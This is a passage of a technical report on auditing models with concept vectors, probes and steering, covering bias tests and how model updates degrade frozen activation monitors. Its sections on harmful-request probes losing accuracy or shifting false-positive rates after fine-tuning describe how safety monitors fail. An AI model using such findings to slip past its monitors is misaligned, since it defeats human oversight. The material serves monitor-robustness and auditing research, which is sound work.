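Here z_Yes and z_No are the two logits. This measure depends on the difference between them, whereas the ordinary TCAV score depends on only one logit. It doesn't account for other answers, such as "It depends". It also changes little when one answer already has a probability near 100%. Raising the difference by 0.1 adds 2.5 percentage points to a probability of 50%, but only 0.1 points to one of 99%. For longer answers, the analyst can generate several responses and count how many contain a given decision.

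For these models, the concept examples are passages of text, ideally in pairs that differ only in the concept, so that the shared content cancels out. For race, Cyberey and colleagues used pairs of messages with the same content in African American Language and in what they call White Mainstream English. Unpaired examples are easier to collect. *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) compares 150 sentences written by GPT-4o for each concept with 150 random passages from the web. The resulting vector may partly represent the difference in style between GPT-4o's writing and web text.

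### Reading, gradients and steering

Analysts use a concept vector in three ways, and an example shows how much the results can differ. Suppose the activation (a1, a2) at the last token is (2, 1), the concept vector is v = (1, 0), and the rest of the model computes the "Yes" logit minus the "No" logit as max(0, a1 − 4) + a2.

- **Reading** measures how much of the concept the text contains. The dot product of the activation and v is 2.
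- **The gradient** measures how the output responds to a very small step along v, as in TCAV. Here it is 0, because a1 is well below 4.
- **Steering** adds a multiple of v to the activation and lets the model carry on from there. Adding v changes nothing, but adding 5v raises the difference from 1 to 4.

The text contains the concept, the output does not respond to it at this point, and a large enough push still changes the answer.

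### Reading environmental, social and governance content

Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026), in *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, tested how well activations reveal whether a sentence concerns environmental, social or governance (ESG) matters. They used sentences from company reports and news articles, with 2,000 expert-labelled sentences for each topic, and four language models with 8 to 31 billion parameters. They compared three methods:

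- They asked the model whether the sentence was about the topic and compared the probabilities of "yes" and "no".
- They trained a linear probe in almost every layer and a second classifier to combine the results.
- They extracted "concept vectors" with an algorithm called the Recursive Feature Machine. It trains a non-linear predictor of the label and finds the directions in which its prediction changes most. A sentence's score is the cosine similarity between its activation and these directions, averaged over layers.

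The names are confusing because what the original TCAV paper calls CAVs come from the linear probes. The table shows the lowest and highest accuracy among the four models on the same 500 test sentences, using the strongest concept vector from the algorithm.

| Topic | Model's own answer | Concept vector | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental | 0.86–0.93 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.94–0.95 |
| Social | 0.80–0.84 | 0.82–0.87 | 0.89–0.91 |
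| Governance | 0.76–0.84 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.86–0.88 |

The probe was more accurate than both other methods in all twelve combinations of model and topic. On average, it beat the model's own answer by 6.1 percentage points and the concept vector by 4.3. Hazenoot and colleagues conclude that activations contain information missing from the model's response. But the probe had also learned how the experts classified sentences from 1,000 labelled examples, while the model was given only a short question or definition. A simple classifier that counts words and word pairs, trained on the same kind of labels, reached 0.856 on governance, higher than any of the four models' own answers. Some of the probe's advantage therefore probably comes from the labels, although 100 of them were enough for it to match the model's own answer in eight of the twelve combinations.

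The choice of model affected the models' own answers but hardly affected the probe. The largest model, Gemma-4-31B-it, gave the least accurate answers on social and governance topics. Its accuracy on governance was 75.6%, little better than the 73% it would get by always answering "no". It was also the only model the researchers ran in a compressed form, which makes the comparison less certain.

The researchers did not score any layer separately, so the study does not show which layers work best. They also advise against using the combined classifier's weights to locate a concept, because the layers' scores are so similar that the weights change considerably from one fit to the next.

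The wording of the prompt around each sentence had a larger effect. Across seven wordings for governance, the concept vector's accuracy varied by 8 to 9 points, a last-token probe's by 3 to 5, and a mean-pooled probe's by at most 2.4. The concept vector was least accurate with wordings that did not define governance. An auditor who repeats a measurement should therefore use the same prompt as well as the same concept examples.

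To test whether the scores also reflect how much of a text is about a topic, the researchers built ten-sentence paragraphs with zero to ten sentences on the topic. The rank correlation between the score and the number of on-topic sentences was 0.82 to 0.93 for mean-pooled probes and 0.41 to 0.83 for the concept vectors. Averaging over tokens suits this test because every sentence then contributes to the score.

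### Measuring bias without a test set

The usual way to test a language model for bias is to write many inputs about different groups and compare the outputs. Gao and colleagues' method, BiasLens, compares concept directions instead. It takes a target concept, such as "doctor", and two reference concepts, such as "male" and "female".

For each concept, the method fits a CAV in every layer with logistic regression on last-token activations. It then steers the model on a short prompt, such as "Identified as". In every layer, it keeps adding the vector until the classifier is 99.9% sure that the concept is present. A sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks an activation down into thousands of mostly inactive features, converts the last layer's activation before and after steering. The difference between the two results, after scaling each to the same length, is the concept's representation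 c:

bias score = |cos(c_doctor, c_male) − cos(c_doctor, c_female)|

If "doctor" has a similarity of 0.6 with "male" and 0.4 with "female", the score is 0.2. The method steers the model but does not measure the model's decisions. The score measures how the model's internal concepts relate to each other, so it is evidence about what the model encodes.

Gao and colleagues compared the score with six existing measures, and the table gives each measure's rank correlation with BiasLens. For the first four measures in the table, the targets were six topics from restaurant and film reviews, such as "food" and "acting", and the references were "positive" and "negative". For the last two, the targets were occupations and the references were "male" and "female".

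| Existing measure | What it compares | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 gap | Accuracy on positive and negative reviews | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Equal opportunity difference | Rates of correctly recognised positive cases in two groups | 0.14 | 0.89 | −0.94 |
| Individual fairness | Outputs for sentences that differ only in sentiment | 0.43 | 0.77 | −0.71 |
| Group fairness | Each group's outputs and the overall distribution | 0.26 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
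| SEAT | Similarity of an occupation to sentences about men and women | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.42 |
| Perplexity test | How predictable the model finds male and female versions of a text | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.15 |

Only four of the 18 correlations are above 0.85, although the paper's summary reports strong agreement, with correlations above that level. With six topics, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be statistically significant at the 0.05 level. By that standard, four of the twelve results for reviews show agreement and one shows disagreement. The existing measures also conflict with each other, especially for Llama, so no method could agree with all of them.

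The results for occupations are weaker than they look. Gao and colleagues included only occupations with a significant SEAT result, but they used a one-sided test. For Gemma 2 2B, this left 15 of 40 occupations, all with associations in the same direction as "sheriff" and "mechanic". The test excluded "receptionist", which had the strongest association (−1.19). BiasLens gives "receptionist" a lower score than "carpenter" (0.27 against 0.32), although "carpenter" has a weaker SEAT association (0.42). For Llama, every occupation scored 0, 0.0039 or 0.0078, and such evenly spaced values suggest that the scores are little more than rounding error.

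Gao and colleagues also argue that the method is robust to the choice of concept examples because the classifiers behind the vectors were over 99% accurate on average, but they did not test this with different examples. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' experiment with two image collections, accurate classifiers for the same concept gave almost unrelated vectors.

The method's main attraction is that it is quick to apply to new questions. In a simulated medical setting, Gemma 2 2B scored 0.11 for "surgery" with public and private insurance as the references. Gao and colleagues interpret this as a closer link between surgery and insured patients. But the score is an absolute value, so it cannot show which group is closer, and without scores for unrelated concepts it is hard to tell whether 0.11 is large. A high score is a reason to test the model's decisions, for example by changing only the insurance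 status in patient descriptions.

### Auditing decisions by steering

Cyberey and colleagues measured decisions directly in three general models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Ministral-8B) and added a specialised model in three of the four tasks.

- **Court trials.** The only evidence is a message by the defendant, in one of the two dialects. The model decides whether to convict or acquit and, separately, between life and death sentences. The legal model Saul-7B also took part.
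- **Credit scoring.** The model rates 1,000 real applicant profiles from a German dataset as good or bad risks. The additional model was Fin-Llama3, trained on financial text.
- **College admissions.** The model admits or rejects applicants based on grades, activities, recommendation letters and a first name.
- **Medical diagnosis.** The model answers multiple-choice exam questions about patients. The additional model was Med-Llama3, trained on biomedical text.

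The researchers tested for race in the trials, for gender in credit scoring and for both in the other two tasks. They treated each as a single line between two groups, which they acknowledge is a gross simplification.

The vectors were computed from separate texts, such as ChatGPT-generated sentences containing gender stereotypes. Each text was weighted by how strongly the model associated it with one group or the other, rather than by human labels. A text about a nurse could therefore count as feminine even without the word "she". This helps an audit detect indirect discrimination, but the result does not separate a response to gender from a response to occupations that the model links with gender. Updating the model can also change the weights, and therefore the vector, even if the texts stay the same.

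To steer the model, the researchers first removed the part of each token's activation that lay along the vector, and then added a chosen amount back:

new activation = old activation − (its component along the vector, measured from a neutral average) + λ · v

The researchers varied λ from −1 (masculine or white) to 1 (feminine or Black) in steps of 0.2, fitted a straight line to the outputs and used its slope as the measure of sensitivity. A model passes the test for a protected attribute if the slope is close enough to zero. They do not specify how close it must be.

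For comparison, they changed the text of the prompt without editing the activations. The table gives the effects in percentage points. A positive number means more convictions for Black defendants than for white ones, or more bad-risk ratings for women than for men. The indirect cue is dialect for convictions and strongly gendered first names for credit. The two steering columns use vectors from different sets of texts.

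| Decision and model | Prompt: indirect cue | Prompt: group named | Steering: first vector | Steering: second vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction, Llama | −1.4 | −14.4 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Conviction, Ministral | −0.3 | −7.8 | 6.6 | 6.4 |
| Conviction, Qwen | −1.9 | −6.4 | 2.3 | 1.8 |
| Conviction, Saul | 2.9 | −14.7 | 19.7 | 4.6 |
| Bad credit, Llama | −4.3 | −0.7 | −5.1 | −4.8 |
| Bad credit, Ministral | −2.9 | −1.2 | −2.4 | −0.9 |
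| Bad credit, Qwen | −0.9 | −1.3 | −1.2 | −1.8 |
| Bad credit, Fin-Llama3 | −1.8 | 1.1 | −3.7 | −2.2 |

(Another table in the paper swaps Qwen's −1.3 and −1.8.) For admissions and diagnosis, most models showed differences of less than one point with both methods. Cyberey and colleagues take this as a sign that steering does not reveal bias everywhere.

In credit scoring, the evidence for steering is good. Stating the applicant's gender changed Llama's ratings by only 0.7 points, but steering suggested a much larger effect in favour of women, and strongly gendered names produced a similar effect. For Fin-Llama3, steering and gendered names showed effects in the same direction, while stating the gender showed an effect in the opposite direction.

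The trials are harder to interpret. Steering towards "Black" raised the conviction rate in all four models, but stating in the prompt that the defendant was Black lowered it by 6 to 15 points. Cyberey and colleagues suggest that the prompts do not match the way the models represent race. Alternatively, the models may have learned to be cautious when race is mentioned explicitly, which would not show up under steering. In that case, both results could be correct for different inputs, and an auditor who reported only one would mislead readers. The largest effect in the study, Saul's 19.7, fell to 4.6 with the second vector, which came from a different layer and had a different scale.

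Effect sizes from prompting and steering are not directly comparable. A prompt-based effect is the difference between two groups of inputs, while a steering effect is the change per unit of λ, and that unit depends on how the researchers scaled the vector.

### Does steering show what the model does unaided?

The main objection to steering is that it may create activations that no real text would produce. In the two-neuron example, the output changed only once a1 rose above 4. If a1 stays below 4 for every real applicant, the concept never affects a decision, even though steering by 5v changes the answer.

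Cyberey and colleagues limit this risk by scaling the vector. They measure the distance along the vector between strongly masculine and strongly feminine texts, then divide it by the difference between the model's own associations for those texts, which are scored from −1 to 1. Suppose the texts lie at −5 and 5, and the associations are −0.5 and 0.5. The scale is then 10 / 1 = 10, so λ = 1 moves an activation to 10, twice as far as a strongly feminine text. If the associations were −1 and 1, the scale would be 5 and λ = 1 would stay within the range of the texts. The scaling is therefore a partial safeguard, and the researchers note that the texts used to set it may not resemble the inputs in a real audit. They also shift every token by the same amount, although some words in ordinary text probably carry much more information about gender than others.

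Even when a line is fitted to many values of λ, the extreme values alone can produce the slope. If the bad-credit rate were 50% for every λ from −1 to 0.8 and 60% at λ = 1, the slope would be 2.3 points, about the size of Ministral's result. An auditor should therefore look at the whole curve. In the trials, conviction rates rose consistently as λ increased, which makes it less likely that the extreme values alone produced the effect.

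The researchers also checked whether steering disturbs the rest of the decision by calculating how much of the variation in the output each of the other variables in the credit profiles explains by itself. Credit history explained 0.33 of the variation in Llama's ratings without steering and 0.34 with it, and no leading variable's share changed by more than 0.01 in any model. A model pushed far outside its normal range would probably not keep using credit history in the same way. But these figures are averages over λ from 0 to 1, so a disturbance at the upper end might not be visible in them. They also don't establish that the vector represents only gender. If it partly represented "reliable with money", steering could lower every applicant's risk rating by the same amount without changing the shares.

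The test with first names is the strongest safeguard because it uses ordinary inputs. Names that are more common among women lay further towards the feminine end of the vector, with correlations of 0.70 to 0.82. But the effect in Llama reached 4.3 points only with names at the very extremes. It fell to 1.3 points when the researchers included names for which up to about 10% of bearers are of the other gender. Steering therefore seems to estimate the response to an unusually strong gender signal, and most real applications would show a smaller effect. Names can also indicate age or ethnicity. The researchers ran this test only for gender in credit scoring, so it does not support the results on race in the trials.

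Two further checks would make a steering audit more convincing. The auditor could measure where real applications lie along the vector and steer only within that range. The auditor could also steer the same distance along random directions, which Cyberey and colleagues do not report doing. If random directions changed the ratings as much as the gender vector did, the result would show that the model is easily disturbed rather than that it uses gender.

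## Experiments that update the model

Updating the model can change a TCAV score even if the auditor uses the same concept examples, comparison examples and class inputs, because the update can change both the concept vector fitted to the examples and the gradients.

### How an update changes a sensitivity

For one input, the conceptual sensitivity S is the dot product of the gradient g and the concept vector v. Its change between the old and the new model has two parts:

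S_new − S_old = (g_new − g_old) · v_old + g_new · (v_new − v_old)

The (g_new − g_old) term is the change in how the output responds to the old direction. The (v_new − v_old) term is the effect of the change in the concept's direction. If we expand both terms, g_new · v_old cancels.

Suppose an update changes the gradient for an input from (2, 1) to (1, 1) and the concept activation vector from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8). The sensitivity falls by 0.6, from 2 to 1.4. The change in the gradient contributes (−1, 0) · (1, 0) = −1, and the change in the vector contributes (1, 1) · (−0.4, 0.8) = 0.4. An auditor who kept the old vector would measure only the gradient's contribution and report a sensitivity of 1.

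The split depends on the order of the two changes. If we change the vector first, using the old gradient, the vector part is (2, 1) · (−0.4, 0.8) = 0 and the gradient part is the whole −0.6. The two splits differ by (g_new − g_old) · (v_new − v_old), which is a product of two changes, so it is very small after a small update.

Both versions subtract the old gradient from the new one neuron by neuron, so they make sense only if each neuron has the same role in both models. Suppose the new model is identical to the old one except that neurons 1 and 2 have been swapped and the later layers adjusted to match, so its outputs are the same for every input. The gradient changes from (2, 1) to (1, 2), the refitted vector becomes (0, 1), and the sensitivity is still 2. Using the old vector with the new model would give 1. The formula gives a gradient part of −1 and a vector part of +1, but neither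 number describes a change in behaviour.

A fine-tuned model starts from the old model's weights, so after a small update its neurons mostly keep their roles. Neurons in models trained from different random weights don't match up this way, even if the models do the same job equally well. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, moved linear probes between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which both have 32 layers with 4,096 numbers per token. On the main tasks, the probes did no better than guessing in the other model. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, reports the same for all six pairings of models trained with different random seeds. If the new model's layer has a different number of neurons, the old vector has the wrong length, so its dot product with the layer's activations can't be computed.

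### Refitted vectors

An auditor who refits the vector on the new model can compare the two scores without shared coordinates, because each score then uses only one model's activations and gradients. The difference of averages, which already copes with the rescaling of single neurons, also copes with more general changes. Suppose an update turns every activation a into M·a + c, where M is an invertible table of weights and c is a list of constants, and the later layers compensate so that the outputs stay the same. The difference of averages becomes M·v, the gradient becomes (M⁻¹)ᵀ·g, and

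[(M⁻¹)ᵀ·g] · [M·v] = g · v

The sensitivities do not change. Scaling the vector to length 1 multiplies them all by the same positive number, which leaves the TCAV score unchanged. The two neurons that traded places are a special case of this. With an SVM, the score also stays the same when an update only rotates the activations.

Schmalwasser and colleagues used FastCAV to refit texture vectors throughout the training of a ResNet50. The vectors' accuracy shows when a texture becomes readable in a layer and whether it stays readable. It does not show how far a vector moved, because accuracy can remain at 95% while the vector turns by 90 degrees. Accuracy is also computed without the gradient.

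In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) measure how far a concept's axis moves during training. At each checkpoint (a saved copy of the model during training), they scale the activations of the concept's examples to length 1 and average them to get the axis. The drift is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the old and new axes. They report broad changes throughout the network while CLIP was learning to match images with text. In other models trained further with reinforcement learning, on questions about images and on mathematics, the changes were local. A few concepts became more sharply defined in particular layers, while most hardly changed.

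The axis is computed without comparison examples, so it contains whatever all inputs have in common as well as the concept. Tang and colleagues tested their concept regions on held-out inputs, half with the concept and half without, and measured what share of the inputs inside each region had the concept. For visual concepts in CLIP's image encoder, the average was 53 to 55%, where 50% would mean the region does not distinguish the concept. Much of the drift they measure for such a concept could therefore be a shift in the activations of all images. Subtracting the average activation of a comparison set at each checkpoint would remove the shift that both sets share.

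### Frozen vectors

Companies often train a probe once, for example to detect harmful requests, and leave it unchanged while the language model it reads goes through several updates. Duan (2026) ran the largest test of this practice in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* Duan trained linear probes on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B for four concepts: harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations and unsafe prompts as opposed to similar safe ones. Each probe read the last token of the prompt in one of six layers. Duan then updated the models, ran the same test prompts through them and applied the old probes.

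The experiments updated models in two ways, by quantisation and by fine-tuning. Quantisation stores a model's numbers with fewer digits so that it takes less memory and computation to run. Fine-tuning used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights while leaving the original ones unchanged. Merged LoRA then adds these weights to the original ones, and QLoRA trains them on top of a quantised model. The table counts combinations of model, concept, update, layer and probe.

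| Update | Combinations | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation with a standard library (8-bit, 4-bit) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantisation of weights and activations (W8A8) | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
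| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Duan's explanation for the difference is that quantisation aims to keep the model's outputs the same, which seems to leave the activations nearly unchanged too, whereas fine-tuning has no such constraint. The 4-bit format did little harm on its own, but QLoRA, which fine-tunes on top of that same format, was the most damaging update, so the damage seems to come from the training.

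There is less evidence than the number of combinations suggests. Merged LoRA has the same weights as LoRA apart from rounding, so the three fine-tuning rows come from four fine-tuned versions of each model, or eight in total. The paper's confidence intervals are too narrow because they are calculated as if every combination were independent. But the gap between 2% and more than 40% is large, appears in both models and hardly depends on the 0.05 cut-off.

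How often the probes degraded also depended on the concept. Across all updates, the AUROC fell by 0.05 or more in 57% of combinations for personal information, 36% for harmful requests, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for unsafe prompts. Duan suggests that fine-tuning may easily displace personal information because it occupies directions in which activations vary little. Some of the fine-tuning also taught the models to remove personal information from text, which could have changed the activations the probe uses. But fine-tuning on refusals hardly affected the probe for unsafe prompts, so training a model on a behaviour does not necessarily degrade the probe for a related concept.

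Bakker and Louizos got a less reassuring result for unsafe prompts, also taken from the XSTest test set. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5 on 256 or 512 examples of refusals. Standard probes lost 8 to 10 AUROC points (hundredths) on the 3-billion-parameter model and 5 to 8 points on the 7-billion-parameter one. Quantisation alone lowered AUROC by less than half a point on the larger model and by 2 to 4 points on the smaller one, mostly in one layer. In Duan's test, even if every large drop for this concept came from fine-tuning, only about 12% of the fine-tuned combinations lost 5 points or more. The two studies used different fine-tuning recipes, and Bakker and Louizos report averages over layers, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. Still, an auditor should not assume that a concept's probe will stay accurate after an update because it did after an earlier one.

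The researchers also tested a probe designed to survive updates. It replaces each activation with a list of its angles to the activations of a fixed set of examples, called anchors, and combines six layers. On the same fine-tuned models, this probe lost 3 to 4 points in the smaller model and about 1 point or less in the larger one. A version that used one layer at a time did worse than the standard probe on the larger model. An anchored probe detects a concept but does not give a fixed direction in a single layer, so an auditor cannot simply substitute it for a CAV.

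Bakker and Louizos normally kept the old model's activations for the anchors. When they ran the anchors through the new model instead, the six-layer probe still lost 3 to 7 points in the smaller model. A rotation would have preserved every angle within a layer, so fine-tuning must have done more than rotate each layer's activations.

Further training can quickly make a frozen probe useless. Dingeto found that probes fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps, for all three random seeds. The models in this test appear to be small, with eight layers, and trained from scratch on stories made by filling in a template. Their activations could change much more in 1,500 steps than those of a finished commercial model would in a round of fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show that further training usually makes probes fail completely.

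### Drift and erasure

A frozen probe can fail because the concept has moved to another direction, which is called representation drift, or because the activations no longer contain it in a form a linear probe can detect. The second case is often called erasure, although a more complex probe might still detect the concept. To tell these cases apart, researchers fit a new probe to the updated model with the old examples. If the new probe works as well as the old one did before the update, the concept has drifted.

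Duan fitted new probes for 42 combinations and recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. If a probe had fallen from 0.90 to 0.80, for example, a new one would typically have reached about 0.90 again. The concepts had therefore drifted in most cases, and the new probes corrected for it.

Refitting helped less in Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*. Their probes read which task belonged to which item in a list given earlier in the prompt. During reinforcement learning on programming tasks, the accuracy of a frozen probe fell from 0.864 to 0.714. The accuracy of a probe refitted at each step fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss. Ravulapalli and Chadha warn against attributing the recovered half to drift and the rest to erasure. A new probe can do worse because, for instance, the concept has become harder to learn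 from the available examples, even if all the information is still there. The public release also lacks some of the data and code needed to check the post-training results.

In one of Dingeto's experiments, further training came closer to erasing the information that probes detect. Dingeto first trained Pythia-160M, a small language model, to keep 64 chosen words easy to detect in one of its layers. New probes could then tell whether each word had occurred in the recent text with an AUROC of about 0.98 to 0.99. After 250 steps of ordinary training without the extra goal, newly fitted probes reached only 0.83 to 0.85. After 2,000 steps they reached 0.79 to 0.81, close to the 0.77 to 0.79 of a model that never had the extra training. A frozen probe would have failed here too, and refitting it could not have restored its original accuracy. This was a single run, and the model had made these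 words easy to detect only because it was rewarded for doing so. Concepts that the model needs for its own task may last longer.

If the refitted classifier's accuracy on held-out examples has fallen close to chance in a TCAV audit, the auditor has no valid score to compare with the old one and can't conclude from this that the new model ignores the concept.

### Repair by realignment

Realignment repairs a frozen probe without labelled examples. The analyst runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a map from the new activations to the matching old ones. The analyst then applies the map to each activation from the new model and gives the result to the old probe. The prompts can be about anything, but the analyst needs the old model or its saved activations.

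Duan tested this on 216 combinations, of which 111 needed repair, and it succeeded in all 111. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUROC, which is fairly lenient, but the average recovery was much higher. For personal information, the realigned probes reached 0.853 to 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The probes got much worse when Duan paired the activations at random or used a random rotation as the map, so the repair depends on a real correspondence between the models.

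Dingeto fitted maps of different complexity to see what kind of change the drift involved. The best rotation recovered only about half of the lost accuracy. A general linear map with a constant, fitted to about 7,000 pairs of activations, restored the accuracy in all nine cases, including those where probes were moved between separately trained models. This agrees with the evidence from the anchors that training stretches and shears the activations as well as rotating them.

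Realigning a CAV after a model update can require a different calculation from realigning a probe. Suppose an update doubles neuron 1's activation and leaves neuron 2 unchanged. Mapping the new activations back to the old model halves neuron 1, so a probe with weights (1, 1) still works if its weights become (0.5, 1). But a concept vector computed as a difference of average activations changes from (1, 1) to (2, 1), because the concept now changes neuron 1 by twice as much. An auditor who used (0.5, 1) as the new concept vector would therefore measure sensitivity along the wrong direction. If the update only rotates the activations, both calculations change a vector in the same way.

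An auditor who still has the concept examples can avoid the problem by refitting. Realignment is mainly useful if the examples are gone, perhaps because they were personal data the organisation had to delete.

### Why the ranking can survive when the threshold fails

A probe used as a filter also needs a threshold. The operator might set it for a false-positive rate of 1%, meaning that the probe flags 1% of harmless prompts. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, tested whether this rate stays the same after the language model is updated. They froze the probe and the threshold, then measured the rate in 18 cases drawn from 16 public model updates, including new versions that developers released.

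The false-positive rate at least doubled in eight of the first nine cases. In the other nine, it at least doubled in two and fell to half or less in one. The two groups differed in both the kind of update and the prompt format, so it is unclear why the first did worse. In the worst case, the rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. But the AUROC changed by at most 0.0058 in all 18 cases, and every probe would have counted as sound under Duan's criteria.

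An update to the model can change the false-positive rate at a fixed threshold without changing the AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts are normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of them. If an update adds 1.3 to the score of every prompt, harmful or harmless, the AUROC stays the same. But the threshold now flags harmless prompts whose old scores were at least 1.03, which is 15% of them. If the update instead multiplies every score by 1.3, the AUROC is again unchanged, and the false-positive rate rises to 3.7%.

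Shire and Kim found that such changes in mean and spread explain most of the change in the rate. They registered predictions in advance for 63 cases, using a calculation from the new mean and standard deviation of the harmless prompts' scores. The predicted change was within a factor of 1.5 of the actual change in 90% of these cases, and in 77% of the 22 cases in which the rate had actually moved, which are a harder test. The same calculation can be used as a check for such changes. On stored harmless prompts across many layers, it flagged 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved, compared with 2% for a check based on AUROC, and it correctly left 90% of the other cases unflagged.

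Setting the threshold again on stored harmless prompts brought the average false-positive rate back to between 0.96 and 1.02 times its target. Realignment preserved the AUROC but was less reliable at keeping the false-positive rate on target. The rate was off by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases tested when the map was fitted by penalised regression, and in 13 of 27 when the map was a rotation. One likely reason for the regression result is that regression predictions vary less than the real values, which narrows the spread of the scores.

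### From probes to TCAV scores

These update studies test whether a probe still detects a concept, which is evidence about the vector. None of them computes a TCAV score or measures how the output responds to the concept, so they provide no evidence about the gradient part of the change.

Tong and Kagal's five networks for telling doctors from nurses differed only in their last layers. A probe in the shared earlier layers would therefore have had the same AUROC in all five, even though the gap between the TCAV scores for "men" and "women" varied widely. A company that checked only such probes after a similar update would have missed the change in TCAV scores.

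These networks were trained side by side as alternatives, not as successive versions of one model in use, but they are the closest thing to a test of TCAV across updates. The nearest evidence on retraining a model from a new random start comes from Rahman and colleagues, whose melanoma classifiers gave quite different concept rankings afterward. No published study appears to compute TCAV scores before and after a routine update of a deployed model, using both frozen and refitted vectors. The studies of frozen probes also do not include gender, ethnicity or any other protected characteristic.

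The threshold results do not apply directly to TCAV either. If an update adds the same constant to every activation and the later layers compensate, a frozen probe's scores all shift and its false-positive rate can rise sharply. The TCAV score does not change, because the gradients and the difference between two averages stay the same.

TCAV has a fixed threshold of zero. Suppose four inputs have sensitivities of 2, 0.3, 0.1 and −0.2, and an update lowers each by 0.2. The inputs keep their order, but one sensitivity drops below zero, so the score falls from 0.75 to 0.5. An auditor should therefore compare the distributions of sensitivities before and after the update. If the score falls because many values near zero changed sign, that is weaker evidence of a new dependence than if large values changed sign.

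A proper test would start with a network that has a planted rule, such as one trained on the coloured shapes in the Elements dataset. Researchers could fine-tune one copy to change the rule and another on data that leave the rule intact. A reliable score would change only for the first copy.

### A four-way comparison

An auditor who has both versions of the model and both sets of examples can separate the effect of the update from the effect of the new examples. The hiring model from earlier scored 0.8 for "female" in spring and 0.6 in autumn, after its developer had updated it and the auditor had collected new photos. The auditor now fits a new vector for each of the four combinations of model and examples. These numbers are invented:

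| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old examples | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| New examples | 0.62 | 0.60 |

Only the examples change down each column, and only the model changes across each row. The change in examples accounts for 0.18 of the 0.20 drop, and the change in model accounts for the other 0.02, so most of the apparent improvement comes from the new photos. Earlier experiments that swapped image collections also suggest that a difference like this can appear without any change in the model.

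The comparison works only if everything else stays the same, including the layer, the fitting method, any prompt around the text and the class inputs. If the auditor used spring's applicants for one column and autumn's for the other, a change in who applied would look like a change in the model.

If the difference between two of the four scores has a standard error of about 0.04, as in the earlier calculation with 30 runs per score, chance is unlikely to explain the drop of 0.18 but could easily explain the drop of 0.02. The auditor can measure the model's effect more precisely by using the same 30 draws of examples for both models and averaging the differences between matching runs, because much of the variation between draws then cancels.

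In this example, changing the examples has the same effect in both models, but this will not always be true. Suppose the bottom right score were 0.70 instead of 0.60. The update would then lower the score by 0.02 with the old examples and raise it by 0.08 with the new ones. This could happen if the new photos include more women in work clothes and the new model responds more strongly to clothing. The auditor would need all four scores to detect this difference. No single number would correctly describe the effect of the update, so the auditor should report both changes and find out how the two sets of photos differ.

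The auditor can get a fifth score by applying the spring vector, frozen, to the new model. Suppose this gives 0.55, while a vector refitted on the new model with the same old examples gives 0.78. An auditor who relied on the frozen vector would report that the update had cut the score by 0.25. To see which score to trust, the auditor can test both vectors as classifiers on held-out examples in the new model. If the frozen vector now has an AUROC of 0.70 and the refitted one 0.95, the concept's direction has drifted and the refitted score is the better measure. If both still detect the concept well, they may represent different mixtures of gender and things that accompany it, and the auditor should compare their directions before drawing a conclusion.

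The four scores show where the change came from, but not which set of photos better represents "female". If the auditor has good reason to prefer the new set, the fair comparison is between the two scores in its row, 0.62 in spring and 0.60 in autumn, and the published spring score of 0.80 needs correcting.

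## What law and audit guidance require when data or models change

The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence, sets its most detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess credit. Most of these requirements do not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amendment to the Act, postponed them in July 2026. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, including those for employment and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices.

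### What a score could be evidence for

A concept measurement could provide evidence of compliance with duties in four of the Act's articles. These duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system and puts it on the market.

| Article | Duty | Possible use of a concept measurement |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Examine the data for harmful biases, and take steps to detect, prevent and correct them | Indicate which biases the model may have learned |
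| 15 | Keep the system accurate and robust throughout its life | Warn that the model relies on something irrelevant, such as scanner type |
| 43 | Repeat the conformity assessment after a substantial modification | Compare the old and new models |
| 72 | Monitor the system after sale | Repeat the same test at regular intervals |

None of these articles names or requires an interpretability method, so no provider has to compute a CAV. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) notes that explainability is a key principle of the Act, but that the Act gives no specific techniques for achieving it in an audit.

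Article 10 covers data, while a TCAV score describes the trained model. If a hiring model is sensitive to "female", the provider knows to check the training data, which may be the cause. A neutral score does not show that the data are balanced. For Article 15, the direct evidence is the error rate on test data. Sensitivity to scanner type suggests that accuracy could fall at a hospital with different scanners, but the provider would have to test the model there to find out.

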